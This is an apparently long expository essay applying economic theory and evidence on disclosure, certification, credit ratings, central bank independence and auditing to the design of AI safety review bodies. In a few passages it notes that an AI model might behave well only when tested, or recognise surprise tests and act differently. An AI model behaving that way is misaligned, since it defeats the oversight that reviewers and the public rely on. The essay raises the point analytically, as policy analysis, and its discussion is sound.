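Suppose that 30 of 100 models are safe, and that a safe model always passes a certain kind of test while an unsafe model passes with probability 0.2. If the developer runs ten such tests on an unsafe model, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89. The developer can then report a genuine pass and omit the failures. A reviewer who thinks this was the only test puts the chance that the model is safe at 68 per cent, when the true figure is 32 per cent, barely above the 30 per cent before testing. Such a reviewer would approve about 92 of the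 100 models, 62 of them unsafe.

If the developer had to report all ten results, an unsafe model would have about one chance in ten million of a clean record. Whether the developer reports every result or only selected ones matters less when the tests all miss the same danger. For example, if all ten tests lasted an hour, a danger that did not show up in one would not show up in any of them, so the developer would have no failures to conceal and the reviewer would learn nothing from the extra passes.

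A reviewer who suspected selection would put the chance of safety at 32 per cent and block everything, so developers of safe models would be worse off for being able to hide results. In practice, people may be less suspicious. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment in which one participant, playing a researcher, could use private information to select a favourable sample before another decided whether to grant approval. The researchers behaved as theory predicted but the evaluators did not, and the researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample.

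The developer of a safe model can answer suspicion by showing all ten passes. Once some developers do this, a developer that shows only one reveals that it lacks the other nine. Asseyer and Weksler trace this "unraveling" argument to several papers from 1978 to 1981, including work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Suppose each developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely, and can either prove its score or stay silent. If everyone stayed silent, the reviewer would assume the average of 50, so developers with scores above 50 would prefer to prove them. The silent developers would then average 25, so those between 25 and 50 would disclose too, and this would continue until only a developer with a score of 0 had nothing to gain by disclosing. The reviewer would therefore learn every score without forcing anyone to disclose.

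Full unravelling requires the reviewer to know that the evidence exists. In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye analysed what happens when it may not exist. Suppose half of the developers have no score and cannot prove it. A silent developer might then be hiding a bad score or might simply not have tested, so the unravelling stops early. Developers with scores below about 41 stay silent, and the reviewer estimates a score of about 41 for every silent developer. Even if nine in ten developers have a score, those who scored below 24 can still hide it.

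AI developers can easily hide unfavorable test results, because there is no limit to the number of tests they could have run and a reviewer cannot tell which they did run. A log of all testing would make this much harder. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) finds that a company gains nothing from seeing its results in private if it can prove them and the evaluator can observe how long the research lasted. For an AI model, the log would have to include tests of earlier versions, and someone other than the developer would have to check that it was complete. Even a complete log wouldn't help with tests that the developer avoided because it feared the results.

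### Who decides when testing stops

The original problem remains even when all results are disclosed. Henry and Ottaviani study a company that gathers evidence a little at a time, paying for it as it goes. Everyone sees each result and updates their estimate of the chance that the product is good. The company wants approval regardless, while the evaluator wants to approve only good products.

If the company can make only one take-it-or-leave-it application, it stops testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough for the evaluator to approve, before further results can weaken it. As the costs of research and delay approach zero, the company does as well as the prosecutor who could design any investigation. In the AI example, a developer that published every result as it came in and chose only when to stop testing would again get 60 of the 100 models approved, half of them unsafe.

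An evaluator that can send the company back for more evidence sets a higher standard for approval. It makes fewer false approvals, but meeting the standard takes longer and costs more, so the company gives up sooner after unfavorable results and abandons some good products. Henry and Ottaviani show that the evaluator does better by announcing in advance a somewhat lower standard than it would otherwise set.

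A simplified version of the AI example shows why. Suppose approval is worth 10 to a developer and the necessary tests cost just under 4. If the reviewer must be 90 per cent sure that a model is safe, the developer has a one-in-three chance of approval, worth 3.3, so it doesn't test and the reviewer approves nothing. If the reviewer announces a bar of 75 per cent, the chance rises to 40 per cent, worth 4, so the developer tests. Of every 100 models, the reviewer then approves 30 safe and 10 unsafe ones, which by its own standards is better than blocking them all. But once the developer has paid for the tests, the reviewer would like to demand stronger evidence. If developers expect it to do so, they won't test. This is time inconsistency again, but here the reviewer is tempted to be too strict.

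Henry and Ottaviani describe related work by McClellan, who finds that the evaluator can do even better by gradually lowering its standard as bad news accumulates, so that the company doesn't give up. An outsider would have trouble distinguishing this policy from capture.

US drug regulation has moved through roughly these arrangements. Early in the twentieth century, companies decided what evidence to present, and doctors and patients decided whether to use the drug. After a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed some 106 people, a 1938 law set up a formal approval process, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gradually gained the power to ask for more data. After the thalidomide disaster, amendments in 1962 led to standards that the agency sets before research begins. The FDA can also stop human trials before they start. Of the 1,410 applications it received in 2013, it put 8.9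 per cent on hold and eventually authorised half of those held. An AI review body with a veto over training runs would have a similar power, although it would mainly be concerned with the danger of the training itself rather than the waste of an unpromising trial.

Henry and Ottaviani also conclude that when research or delay is costly enough, society does better to let the company decide when to stop. The evaluator in their theory ignores the cost of the tests and the company's gain from approval, so it demands too much evidence. AI developers could cite this result against a strict reviewer, but it depends on counting only the gains and losses of the company and the evaluator. A frontier developer's gain from an early release may come largely at the expense of its rivals, so society may gain much less than the developer does. Much of the harm may also fall on people outside the transaction,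 and both differences favour the stricter arrangements.

The theory also assumes that every test carries some information about the truth. If an AI model behaved well only when being tested, more testing would produce more favorable results without bringing the reviewer closer to the truth. Approval is final in the basic theory, though Henry and Ottaviani mention later work with Loseto in which a regulator can reverse it. A developer can withdraw a model it sells through online accounts, but it cannot recall one it has released for public download.

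### Certifiers that live on their fees

In the models so far, reviewers want only to make the right decision. A private certifier also wants to make money. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, finds that in a class of markets a monopoly certifier earns most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard.

Suppose products have a quality between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and buyers pay whatever they expect a product to be worth. If the certifier publishes exact scores, it earns the most by charging 25. Sellers of products above 50 buy a score, and the rest sell uncertified at their average value of 25. The certifier earns an average of 12.5 per product on the market. Now suppose it gives the same certificate to every product above a very low standard, and buyers assume the worst of any product without one. Every seller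 then needs a certificate, and buyers pay about 50 for a certified product. The certifier can charge almost 50 and earn nearly four times as much as before, although buyers learn almost nothing from the certificate.

Lizzeri shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation. Regulation may also help. *Coarse Grades* points out that the voluntary US Energy Star label shows only that a household product meets an efficiency standard, while the mandatory label for large appliances gives the exact energy use. A law on independent verification organisations could similarly require them to publish their findings along with the certificate. Even an imperfect certifier may do some good if sellers can improve their products in response. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001) finds that a certifier raises quality in that case, but not as much as fully informed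 buyers would. An AI certificate might likewise make developers somewhat more careful, but not careful enough.

Lizzeri assumes that the certifier doesn't lie. In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) asks what keeps a certifier honest when a seller offers it a bribe for a false top grade. In his model, buyers learn the product's true quality after using it, and they never again trust a certifier they have caught lying. The certifier therefore stays honest if it would lose more in future profits than the bribe is worth.

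In the market with qualities from 0 to 100, a certifier that publishes exact scores at a price of 25 leaves uncertified products selling for 25. A seller would pay up to 75 for a false score of 100. If testing costs nothing and a bribe is worth its full amount to the certifier, the comparison looks like this:

| Price of an honest certificate | Expected profit per period | Largest dangerous bribe | Periods of profit that equal the bribe |
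|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 90 | 11.3 |
| 25 (most profitable price) | 12.5 | 75 | 6 |
| 29 | 12.1 | 71 | 5.8 |

A certifier that charges low fees has less to lose from dishonesty and is more tempted by it. The fee that best protects honesty is higher than even a monopolist would choose, because a higher fee leaves better products in the uncertified group and so reduces what a seller would pay to get out of it. Strausz also finds that honest certification tends towards monopoly, because when several certifiers share the work, each has less future business at stake.

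After the American energy company Enron collapsed, a US law of 2002 separated auditing from consulting to reduce the threat of capture. Strausz remarks that the law could instead increase that threat, because it shrinks the future income that an honest auditor stands to lose. The same could be true of AI Evaluator Forum's condition that an evaluator do no other significant business with a frontier company. Income from such business encourages honesty if the evaluator would lose it only when somebody exposed a false report, but it works as a bribe if the developer can also take it away after an unfavourable report.

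Strausz rules out much of the second danger by assuming that each seller appears once and then leaves the market. AI has a handful of frontier developers, and each can reward or punish an evaluator for years. His assumption that buyers learn the truth fits AI even less well. If only one lie in a hundred came to light, the certifier charging 25 would need future business worth about 600 periods of profit, rather than 6, to resist the bribe. *Honest versus Misleading Certification* considers environmental labels, which certify qualities that consumers struggle to observe, and finds that a certifier can be honest only if it values social welfare more than profit. This finding supports public or non-profit AI reviewers, provided that outsiders can tell what motivates them.

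Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that a certifier can reduce the threat of capture by issuing less precise certificates. A seller has less reason to bribe a certifier for a top grade if there is no top grade. Under a simple pass or fail, however, a developer whose AI model narrowly misses the standard would lose the whole value of the certificate.

### Shopping for a favourable verdict

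A developer that can choose among reviewers may be able to get an unsafe model approved even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose it submits the model to three reviewers, each with a 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing it, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. If one does, the developer can publish that verdict and withhold the others.

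*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009), written after the failure of highly rated mortgage investments, models how issuers' fees affect credit ratings. A rating agency receives an imperfect private signal about an investment and offers the issuer a rating. The issuer pays the main fee only if it publishes the rating, and it never pays for a bad one, so the agency earns that fee only by giving good ratings. Some investors understand these incentives, while others take ratings at face value.

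Concern for its reputation discourages the agency from inflating ratings. Suppose its signal is right with probability e, a bad investment defaults with probability p, and its future business is worth ρ. If it gives a good rating despite a bad signal, it expects to lose e × p × ρ. It rates honestly when the fee is below this amount and rates everything as good when the fee is above it. With e = 0.9, p = 0.5 and ρ = 100, the agency would inflate ratings only for a fee above 45. If the bad outcome were instead an AI catastrophe with a probability of one in a thousand, any fee above 0.09 would be enough.

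Issuers will pay more for a good rating when a larger share of investors trusts ratings. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect more rating inflation in booms, when they think fewer investors check for themselves. An AI boom could have the same effect if customers and legislators accepted a certificate because everyone else did.

Competition helps in Lizzeri's theory because buyers draw the correct conclusion from every certificate and from its absence. In the ratings theory, where some investors are trusting and issuers can bury bad ratings, two agencies can serve investors worse than one equally honest agency, because the issuer has more chances to shop for a flattering rating. Competition also reduces what an agency can earn from a false rating, but it probably reduces the future business that a liar would lose as well. Shopping is easier when assets are complex. *Ratings Shopping and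 Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) assumes that all agencies are truthful, yet noisier information still gives issuers more opportunity to exploit trusting investors, as Bolton and colleagues summarise the result. Evaluations of frontier AI models are noisy too, so a system of competing licensed verifiers would need some protection against shopping even if every verifier were honest.

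Bolton and colleagues examine an agreement between New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, and the three main credit rating agencies. Under it, issuers pay in advance, regardless of the rating they receive. In their theory, this makes the agencies truthful but still lets issuers hide bad ratings, so they add a ban on shopping for ratings. Charging investors instead of issuers can work equally well but may need more government supervision.

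All of these plans may weaken an agency's incentive to investigate carefully, because it receives the same fee for superficial work. A reviewer with a guaranteed fee has no financial reason to flatter the developer, but it also has no financial reason to spend a week looking for a danger that an hour's test would miss.

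## What data on central banks and checks and balances show

Central banks are the best test of the prediction that handing a decision to an insulated body makes a promise more believable. To compare them, economists first had to measure how independent each one was.

### Scoring a central bank's independence

In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) scored the central bank laws of 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 on sixteen items, each from 0 to 1. A weighted average of these scores measures the legal independence of each country's central bank.

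| Group of items | Weight | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| The governor | 20% | A long term; appointment by someone other than a minister; dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy; no second job in government |
| Policy decisions | 15% | The bank sets policy, has the last word in disputes and has a say in the government's budget |
| Objectives | 15% | Price stability is the main or only goal |
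| Lending to the government | 50% | Strict limits on how much the bank may lend, to whom and on what terms |

Lending gets half of the weight because governments that cause severe inflation usually do it by making the central bank finance their spending. An AI review body lends nothing, so adapting the index to AI means replacing this half. The rule on dismissal counts for only 5 per cent. A law that allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy, such as a crime, scores 0.83 on that item, and a law that lets the executive dismiss the governor unconditionally scores 0. Replacing the first rule with the second would lower a country's overall score by only 0.04, even if fear of dismissal kept the governor from ever raising interest rates again.

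Practice can also differ from the law, so the same study counts how often each country replaced its governor. Argentina had a new one about every thirteen months. Elected governments last four or five years in many countries, and governors who usually leave sooner than that probably depend on the government's goodwill. Slow turnover doesn't show independence as clearly, since a governor who always obeys may keep the job for decades.

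### Lower inflation at no visible cost

Among industrial countries, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti found lower inflation where the law gave the central bank more independence. Among developing countries, the law made no detectable difference, but inflation was higher where central bank governors were replaced frequently. To stop a few hyperinflations from swamping the averages, they measured the share of money's value lost in a year, π/(1 + π), so that 100 per cent inflation counts as 0.5 and 1,000 per cent as 0.91. They also found that causation between turnover and inflation probably runs both ways, since repeated dismissals may cause a government to lose control of prices, and high inflation may lead it to dismiss a governor.

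*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared sixteen rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged about 3 per cent inflation a year. New Zealand and Spain, which had two of the least independent, averaged about 8 per cent. Growth and unemployment were no worse and no more volatile in the countries with independent banks, although Rogoff's theory predicts unstable employment under a conservative central banker.

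This evidence is a set of averages for sixteen countries, not adjusted for other differences between them. Belgium had about the same inflation as the United States although its central bank scored much lower. For much of the period Belgium tied its currency to Germany's, which gave it another way to restrain inflation.

### Posen's objection

Adam Posen argued in *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation* (1993) that opposition to inflation could by itself explain why countries with independent central banks have lower inflation. Some countries have powerful groups that oppose inflation, above all banks, which lose money on their loans when prices rise unexpectedly. These groups press for an independent central bank and defend it when it raises interest rates. If so, copying a central bank independence law into a country without such groups would do little to lower inflation.

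In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), Posen tested this with a measure of the financial sector's ability to oppose inflation, based on features such as whether ordinary banks may also deal in securities, whether an agency other than the central bank supervises them, and whether the country is federal. The measure predicted both central bank independence and low inflation, and once Posen controlled for it, independence explained little of the remaining variation in inflation. The AI version of the objection is that a country whose voters and engineers care about AI safety would have both a strict review body and careful developers, and the body would have done little to make the developers careful.

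If people believe a central bank will bring inflation down, wage rises should shrink at once and inflation should fall without much unemployment. Posen tested this in *Central Bank Independence and Disinflationary Credibility* (1998) and found that bringing inflation down did just as much economic harm in industrial countries with independent central banks as in others. These banks may have kept inflation low because they were willing to cause recessions, rather than because people believed them. A strict AI review body could likewise keep dangerous models off the market for years without anyone trusting its approvals.

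One answer to Posen is to look at the days around a reform, when a country's attitude to inflation has no time to change. In May 1997 a newly elected British government unexpectedly let the Bank of England set interest rates. The gap in yield between ordinary British government bonds and those whose payments rise with prices roughly measures the inflation investors expect. Mark Spiegel (1998) found that this gap fell by around half a percentage point on long-dated bonds after the announcement. Gürkaynak, Levin and Swanson (2010), in *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?*, studied how bond prices respond to economic news. Before the reform, surprising news changed the inflation British investors expected many years ahead, but afterwards it had hardly any effect. Such news still changed long-run expectations in the United States, which then had no official inflation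 target.

This is better evidence of credibility than any comparison of averages, but it comes from only one country. The announcement may also have persuaded investors that the new government was more cautious than they had feared, which would have lowered their expectations regardless of the Bank's legal position.

### Independence works in some countries only

Another answer is to follow the same countries over time, so that fixed national attitudes cancel out. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan published two studies in 2010 that seem to disagree. *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* pools 59 earlier studies, corrects for journals' tendency to publish striking results, and still finds that independence lowers inflation. *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Revisited* follows more than a hundred countries from 1980 to 2005 and allows the effect to vary by country. It finds no general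 effect, and a clear one only in a minority of countries. Both can be right if independence lowers inflation only in some countries. Garriga and Rodriguez (2020), in *More Effective than We Thought*, found lower inflation under more independent banks across 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013, especially in the more democratic ones.

In *The Limits of Delegation*, Keefer and Stasavage (2003) had already proposed a reason for the difference. They combined the legal index with yearly counts of the veto players in rich and poor countries from the 1970s to the 1990s. Legal independence reliably reduced inflation where several veto players had to agree on any change, but not where a single person or party controlled the government. The reduction was larger when the veto players held more opposed views. Governments with several veto players were also less likely to replace the central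 bank's governor for political reasons. These results fit the prediction that politicians who disagree cannot easily act together against an agency.

*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) compared inflation before and after countries reformed their central banks, and grouped the countries by how tightly courts, legislatures and other institutions constrained the executive. Inflation fell most in countries with moderate constraints. Reform achieved little where constraints were weak, because rulers could ignore it. Zimbabwe strengthened its central bank's legal position in the mid-1990s and had one of the worst hyperinflations in history little more than a decade later. Reform also achieved little where constraints were strong, because those governments had mostly avoided high inflation already.

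Both studies suggest that a review body would have little real effect in a country with one dominant ruler. They differ about countries with strong checks and balances, which include several that might review frontier models. The small effect that Acemoglu and colleagues find in those countries probably does not carry over to AI. Courts and legislatures there had already prevented the worst monetary policy, but they have no comparable history of preventing companies from racing each other.

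The same study reports a "seesaw" effect, in which governments that lost control of the central bank served their supporters in other ways, notably by raising public spending. An AI developer forbidden to sell a model might similarly use it internally. A review body that controlled only public releases would then appear successful while much of the risk remained.

### England after 1688

The best-known historical case is the English Crown's promise to repay its debts. Stuart kings had forced wealthy subjects to lend to them, and in 1672 Charles II suspended payments to many of his creditors. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and spending, and judges later gained protection from dismissal by the king. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) argues that these checks made royal promises credible. The main evidence is that lenders lent the new government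 much more money. Its debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to about £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in the 1730s.

Critics dispute the timing and the cause. Gregory Clark (1996) studied returns on private land and loans over more than two centuries and found no sign of an effect from 1688, although safer property should have lowered those returns. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, show that Britain still paid more to borrow than the Netherlands for decades, and that its borrowing costs rose and fell mainly with wars. If checks and balances did create trust among lenders, it took about a generation to appear in borrowing costs.

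David Stasavage finds that the government's borrowing costs fell lastingly only when the Whigs came to dominate Parliament after 1715. Owners of government debt mostly supported the Whigs, while the Tories represented the landowners whose taxes repaid it. On this account, a second veto player reassured lenders only once it would lose money from a default. In the override example, too, the second chamber protected the review body's verdict because the chamber's own voters would bear the harm.

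### Nixon, Burns and pressure within the law

In 1971, President Nixon put heavy pressure on the Federal Reserve's chairman, Arthur Burns, to keep interest rates low before the 1972 election, although the Fed's legal independence had not changed. White House recordings capture Nixon urging Burns to expand the money supply. Nixon's aides also planted a false story that Burns had asked for a pay rise while calling for wage restraint, and hinted that the president might enlarge the Fed's board to outvote him. The Fed eased monetary policy, Nixon won, and inflation later climbed above 10 per cent, though the 1973 oil crisis caused part of that rise.

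Thomas Drechsel, in *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), tries to isolate the effect of pressure on prices and output. He collected records of more than 800 personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Nixon had 160 such contacts, while Bill Clinton had six in eight years. Because some contacts may be ordinary consultation, Drechsel uses Nixon's well-documented campaign against Fed chair Arthur Burns to identify pressure in a statistical model of the economy. He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, eventually raises prices by around 7 or 8 per cent without raising output.

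The estimate depends on interpreting the events of 1971 correctly. Some economists think Burns would have kept monetary policy loose anyway, because he blamed inflation on unions and large firms and doubted that higher interest rates could cure it. If they are right, Drechsel's method attributes some of Burns's own mistakes to Nixon. The episode still shows a weakness in the legal index, which would have given the Fed the same score with or without the phone calls.

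### The removal rulings of June 2026

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The majority overruled whatever remained of a 1935 precedent that had protected them. It reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues on behalf of the United States, so the president must be able to dismiss the people who exercise that power.

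The same day, the Supreme Court reached the opposite result for the Fed in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). President Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denies. The Court voted five to four to let her stay in office while her case continued. It held that the president may dismiss a governor only for a substantial reason, after giving her notice and a chance to respond. The opinion includes a short history of credible commitment. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that it had to "tie its own hands" by giving that power to a separate bank. In 1790 Alexander Hamilton wanted a national bank under private direction so that it could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies".

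The Court upheld the Fed's protection largely because the early national banks had also been independent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Fed the only exception so far to the general rule and suggests that other bodies may need a precedent from the founding era, which an AI review body would struggle to find. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only monetary policy should be exempt, and Justice Barrett, who joined the majority in that case, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions. A future court might therefore widen or abolish the exception.

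For a new American agency, the rulings create a trade-off between power and independence from the president. A body that could license frontier models or block their release would be enforcing the law against private companies, so the president could almost certainly dismiss its leaders at will. A body that only examined models and reported to Congress might keep some protection, because the Supreme Court contrasted executive powers with powers "of an investigative and informative nature" and declined to settle the status of every office. But the Court did not guarantee that protection. The body's staff could also be easier to dismiss. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and that it cited no exception for civil service protections, although other precedents still support them.

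Congress has some alternatives to protecting officials from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists Senate approval of appointments, a minimum number of members for any decision, and a supermajority rule that would require a vote from the party out of power. It warns that such rules could leave an agency slow or unable to act.

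If an AI review body lost too many members to act, the effect would depend on whether developers needed its approval to release a model. Suppose a five-member body needs four votes to act and the president dismisses two members, as Trump did at the FTC. If the law requires approval, every release stops, and the president has a reason to fill the seats. If developers may release a model unless the body votes to block it, the remaining members cannot block any release. A supermajority rule would therefore protect the public only in a system that requires prior approval.

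Veto players can protect an agency by blocking attempts to abolish it, but if its legal mandate has an expiry date, they can also threaten it by blocking renewal. Congress voted in 1832 to renew the fixed-term charter of the Second Bank of the United States, but President Jackson vetoed the bill. After the charter expired, the country had no central bank for almost eighty years. An AI law that lapsed after five years to avoid outdated rules would also let any single veto player block its renewal.

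The majority in *Slaughter* also argues against insulating agencies from the president. It says that voters need to know whom to blame when officials use power badly, and that an agency free of the president may become more dependent on Congress. An AI review body could easily have this problem, since the legislators who set its budget might have constituents who hope for new data centres. But the majority in *Cook* recognised that the threat of dismissal can affect how a governor votes. If any alleged misstep could become a pretext for removal, it wrote, "Nothing could be more corrosive" of the independence Congress wanted.

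Cook's position is still uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that the White House set up a committee of three administration officials to consider whether there is cause to dismiss her, and that in November her lawyers refused to take part in a December hearing, calling the committee a "façade" for a decision already made. She has always voted with the majority on interest rates, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry*, and that majority raised rates in September, against the president's wishes. So the pressure has not visibly changed policy. Neither the legal index nor the turnover rate would reflect this pressure, since the law protects Cook and she still has her job.

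### Whether the results transfer to AI

An AI review body would lack four things that helped make central banks credible: an observable target, a long record, its own data and a public that can react at once. It would need a government's help to have an instrument of its own.

The studies of central banks could all use published inflation figures, but no comparable figures exist for the safety of AI models. A visible rule, such as rejecting every model that fails a published test, would only partly make up for this, because developers would learn to build models that pass the test whether or not the models are safe.

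The evidence on central banks also covers decades. English lenders may have needed a generation to trust Parliament, and Alesina and Summers averaged inflation over 34 years. The oldest government institutes for AI safety date from 2023, and the models they examine are obsolete within a year or two. A review body could build a track record faster by publishing forecasts that people can soon check, such as how many serious flaws users will report in a model's first three months. Accurate forecasts would show that the body understands common faults, but they would be little evidence of how well it judges rare catastrophes.

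A central bank collects figures from the banks it deals with and can usually rely on a national statistical office for price data. In Argentina, the government that was tempted to inflate also controlled the figures, and from 2007 the statistical office reported implausibly low inflation. Alberto Cavallo (2013) gathered prices from supermarket websites, which anyone can check, and found that they were rising nearly three times as fast as the official index. An outsider who distrusts a developer's account of a model's training has no comparable public source and must ask the developer for more evidence.

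A central bank also changes interest rates directly, through its own dealings with commercial banks and without a minister's sign-off. A review body's veto takes effect only if the developer obeys it or the state enforces it. A law could narrow this difference by forbidding data centres to run a model without the body's approval, but the body would still depend on the data centres to comply and on officials to punish those that did not.

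Bond investors react within minutes to signs that a central bank is weak. In *Threats to Central Bank Independence*, Bianchi, Gómez-Cram and colleagues (2023) compared markets just before and after President Trump's tweets criticising the Fed, and found that investors immediately expected lower interest rates. Bondholders watch the Fed closely because inflation costs them money. Shareholders in an AI company have the opposite interest, since a lenient verdict brings them revenue while other people bear most of the risk, so the company's share price might rise if a reviewer gave way to pressure. An insurer liable for AI disasters would have a bondholder's reason to be suspicious and could raise its premium the next day, but like the reviewer, it would rely on the developer's evidence.

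## Experiments on auditors chosen, paid or supplied by those they audit

Reviewers of AI safety face pressure from the developers they review as well as from governments. Studies of central banks provide little evidence about pressure from the party under review. Studies of auditors provide more, because researchers can change who hires an auditor and then compare the auditor's reports with measurements made by someone else. Four economists did this in the Indian state of Gujarat.

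### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory picks and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, samples the air and water leaving the plant, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) lists several safeguards. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, no audit firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that files false reports can lose its certificate. But auditors and people at the plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200, while proper sampling and laboratory work cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so auditors who charged that little were probably not taking all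 the samples.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and the researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid every auditor the same 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then made surprise visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely auditors' readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors, and the colleges made surprise visits to some of these plants near the end of the second year.

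The table gives approximate shares, worked out from the study's regression estimates.

| Readings within the legal limit | Plant picks and pays | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore eliminated about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just within the limit. For airborne particles, they placed 73 per cent of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit, but the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range. The colleges found 59 per cent of plants above the limit, compared with 7 per cent in the auditors' reports. Auditors still did this to some extent under the new system, placing 39 per cent of plants in the range just below the limit, where the colleges found 14 per cent.

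Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant in the new system than at one in the old system, so the improvement did not depend on better firms joining the new one. An AI evaluator's past honesty may likewise be weak protection if the evaluator starts working for clients who can replace it.

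Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group's. A few extremely dirty plants in that group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

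The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it was over ten times the limit. Honest AI evaluations would probably have a similarly uneven effect. If regulators punished only extreme failures, developers would have little reason to fix less serious ones.

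In each year of the experiment, about three in ten plants filed no audit, and under the old system these seem to have included the dirtiest ones. Better incentives for auditors did not lead more plants to submit to an audit. A voluntary review scheme for AI could have the same gap, since the developers with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to stay out.

### Which parts of the package mattered

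The experiment shows that the package worked as a whole, but not how much random assignment, central payment and re-checks each contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. A plant could bribe an assigned auditor if nobody checked the readings, and checks would achieve less if the plant could still hire a lenient auditor the next year. They also think higher pay alone would have changed little, since auditors could have kept the money and reported as before.

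The researchers can say slightly more about accuracy pay, because it began a year later. Gujarat's auditors earned more if their readings matched a second measurement, whether the result was good or bad for the plant. When this pay began, reported pollution in the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants. Nobody randomised the timing, so something else may have changed that season. But the rise suggests that accuracy pay could help with a problem in the theory of credit ratings, where an agency with a guaranteed fee has no financial reason to investigate carefully.

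A law could require AI developers to pay into a common fund and let a regulator assign evaluators at random. The Gujarat experiment would be evidence for this scheme only if the law also required re-checks, and these would need to be more frequent than in Gujarat. If each reading or review had a one-in-five chance of being re-checked, an auditor who falsified ten readings would have about an 11 per cent chance of escaping every check, while an AI evaluator that reviewed only two models a year would have a 64 per cent chance of escaping every check that year.

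Assigning auditors at random would also be harder in AI. The experiment began with 42 audit firms, but only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of them hope for more work from the same few developers. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor must invest heavily in learning a client's business. Longer assignments would suit AI, but they would give evaluators and developers more time to grow close.

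The most important difference is that the reviewers in Gujarat could measure the smoke directly. The colleges took samples from the boiler chimney with standard equipment and compared them with a legal limit in milligrams per cubic metre. An AI re-checker depends on the developer to supply the model. If the developer supplied the right one, repeating an evaluator's tests would reveal false reporting, but not a danger that the tests had missed.

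Surprise visits helped in Gujarat because auditors otherwise made appointments, which let a plant run its pollution controls properly just for the day. They would not help against an AI model that recognised tests and behaved differently in them. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

### When borrowers began to pay for ratings

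Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for the grades, but Moody's began charging the borrowers, or issuers, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies often rated the same bonds, but issuers paid only Moody's. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this period as a natural experiment in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*

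Before S&P switched to charging issuers, it rated bonds lower than Moody's did. After the switch, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimate saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. Ratings rose only where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, either because it could expect a higher fee or because the bond was weaker and the issuer had more to gain.

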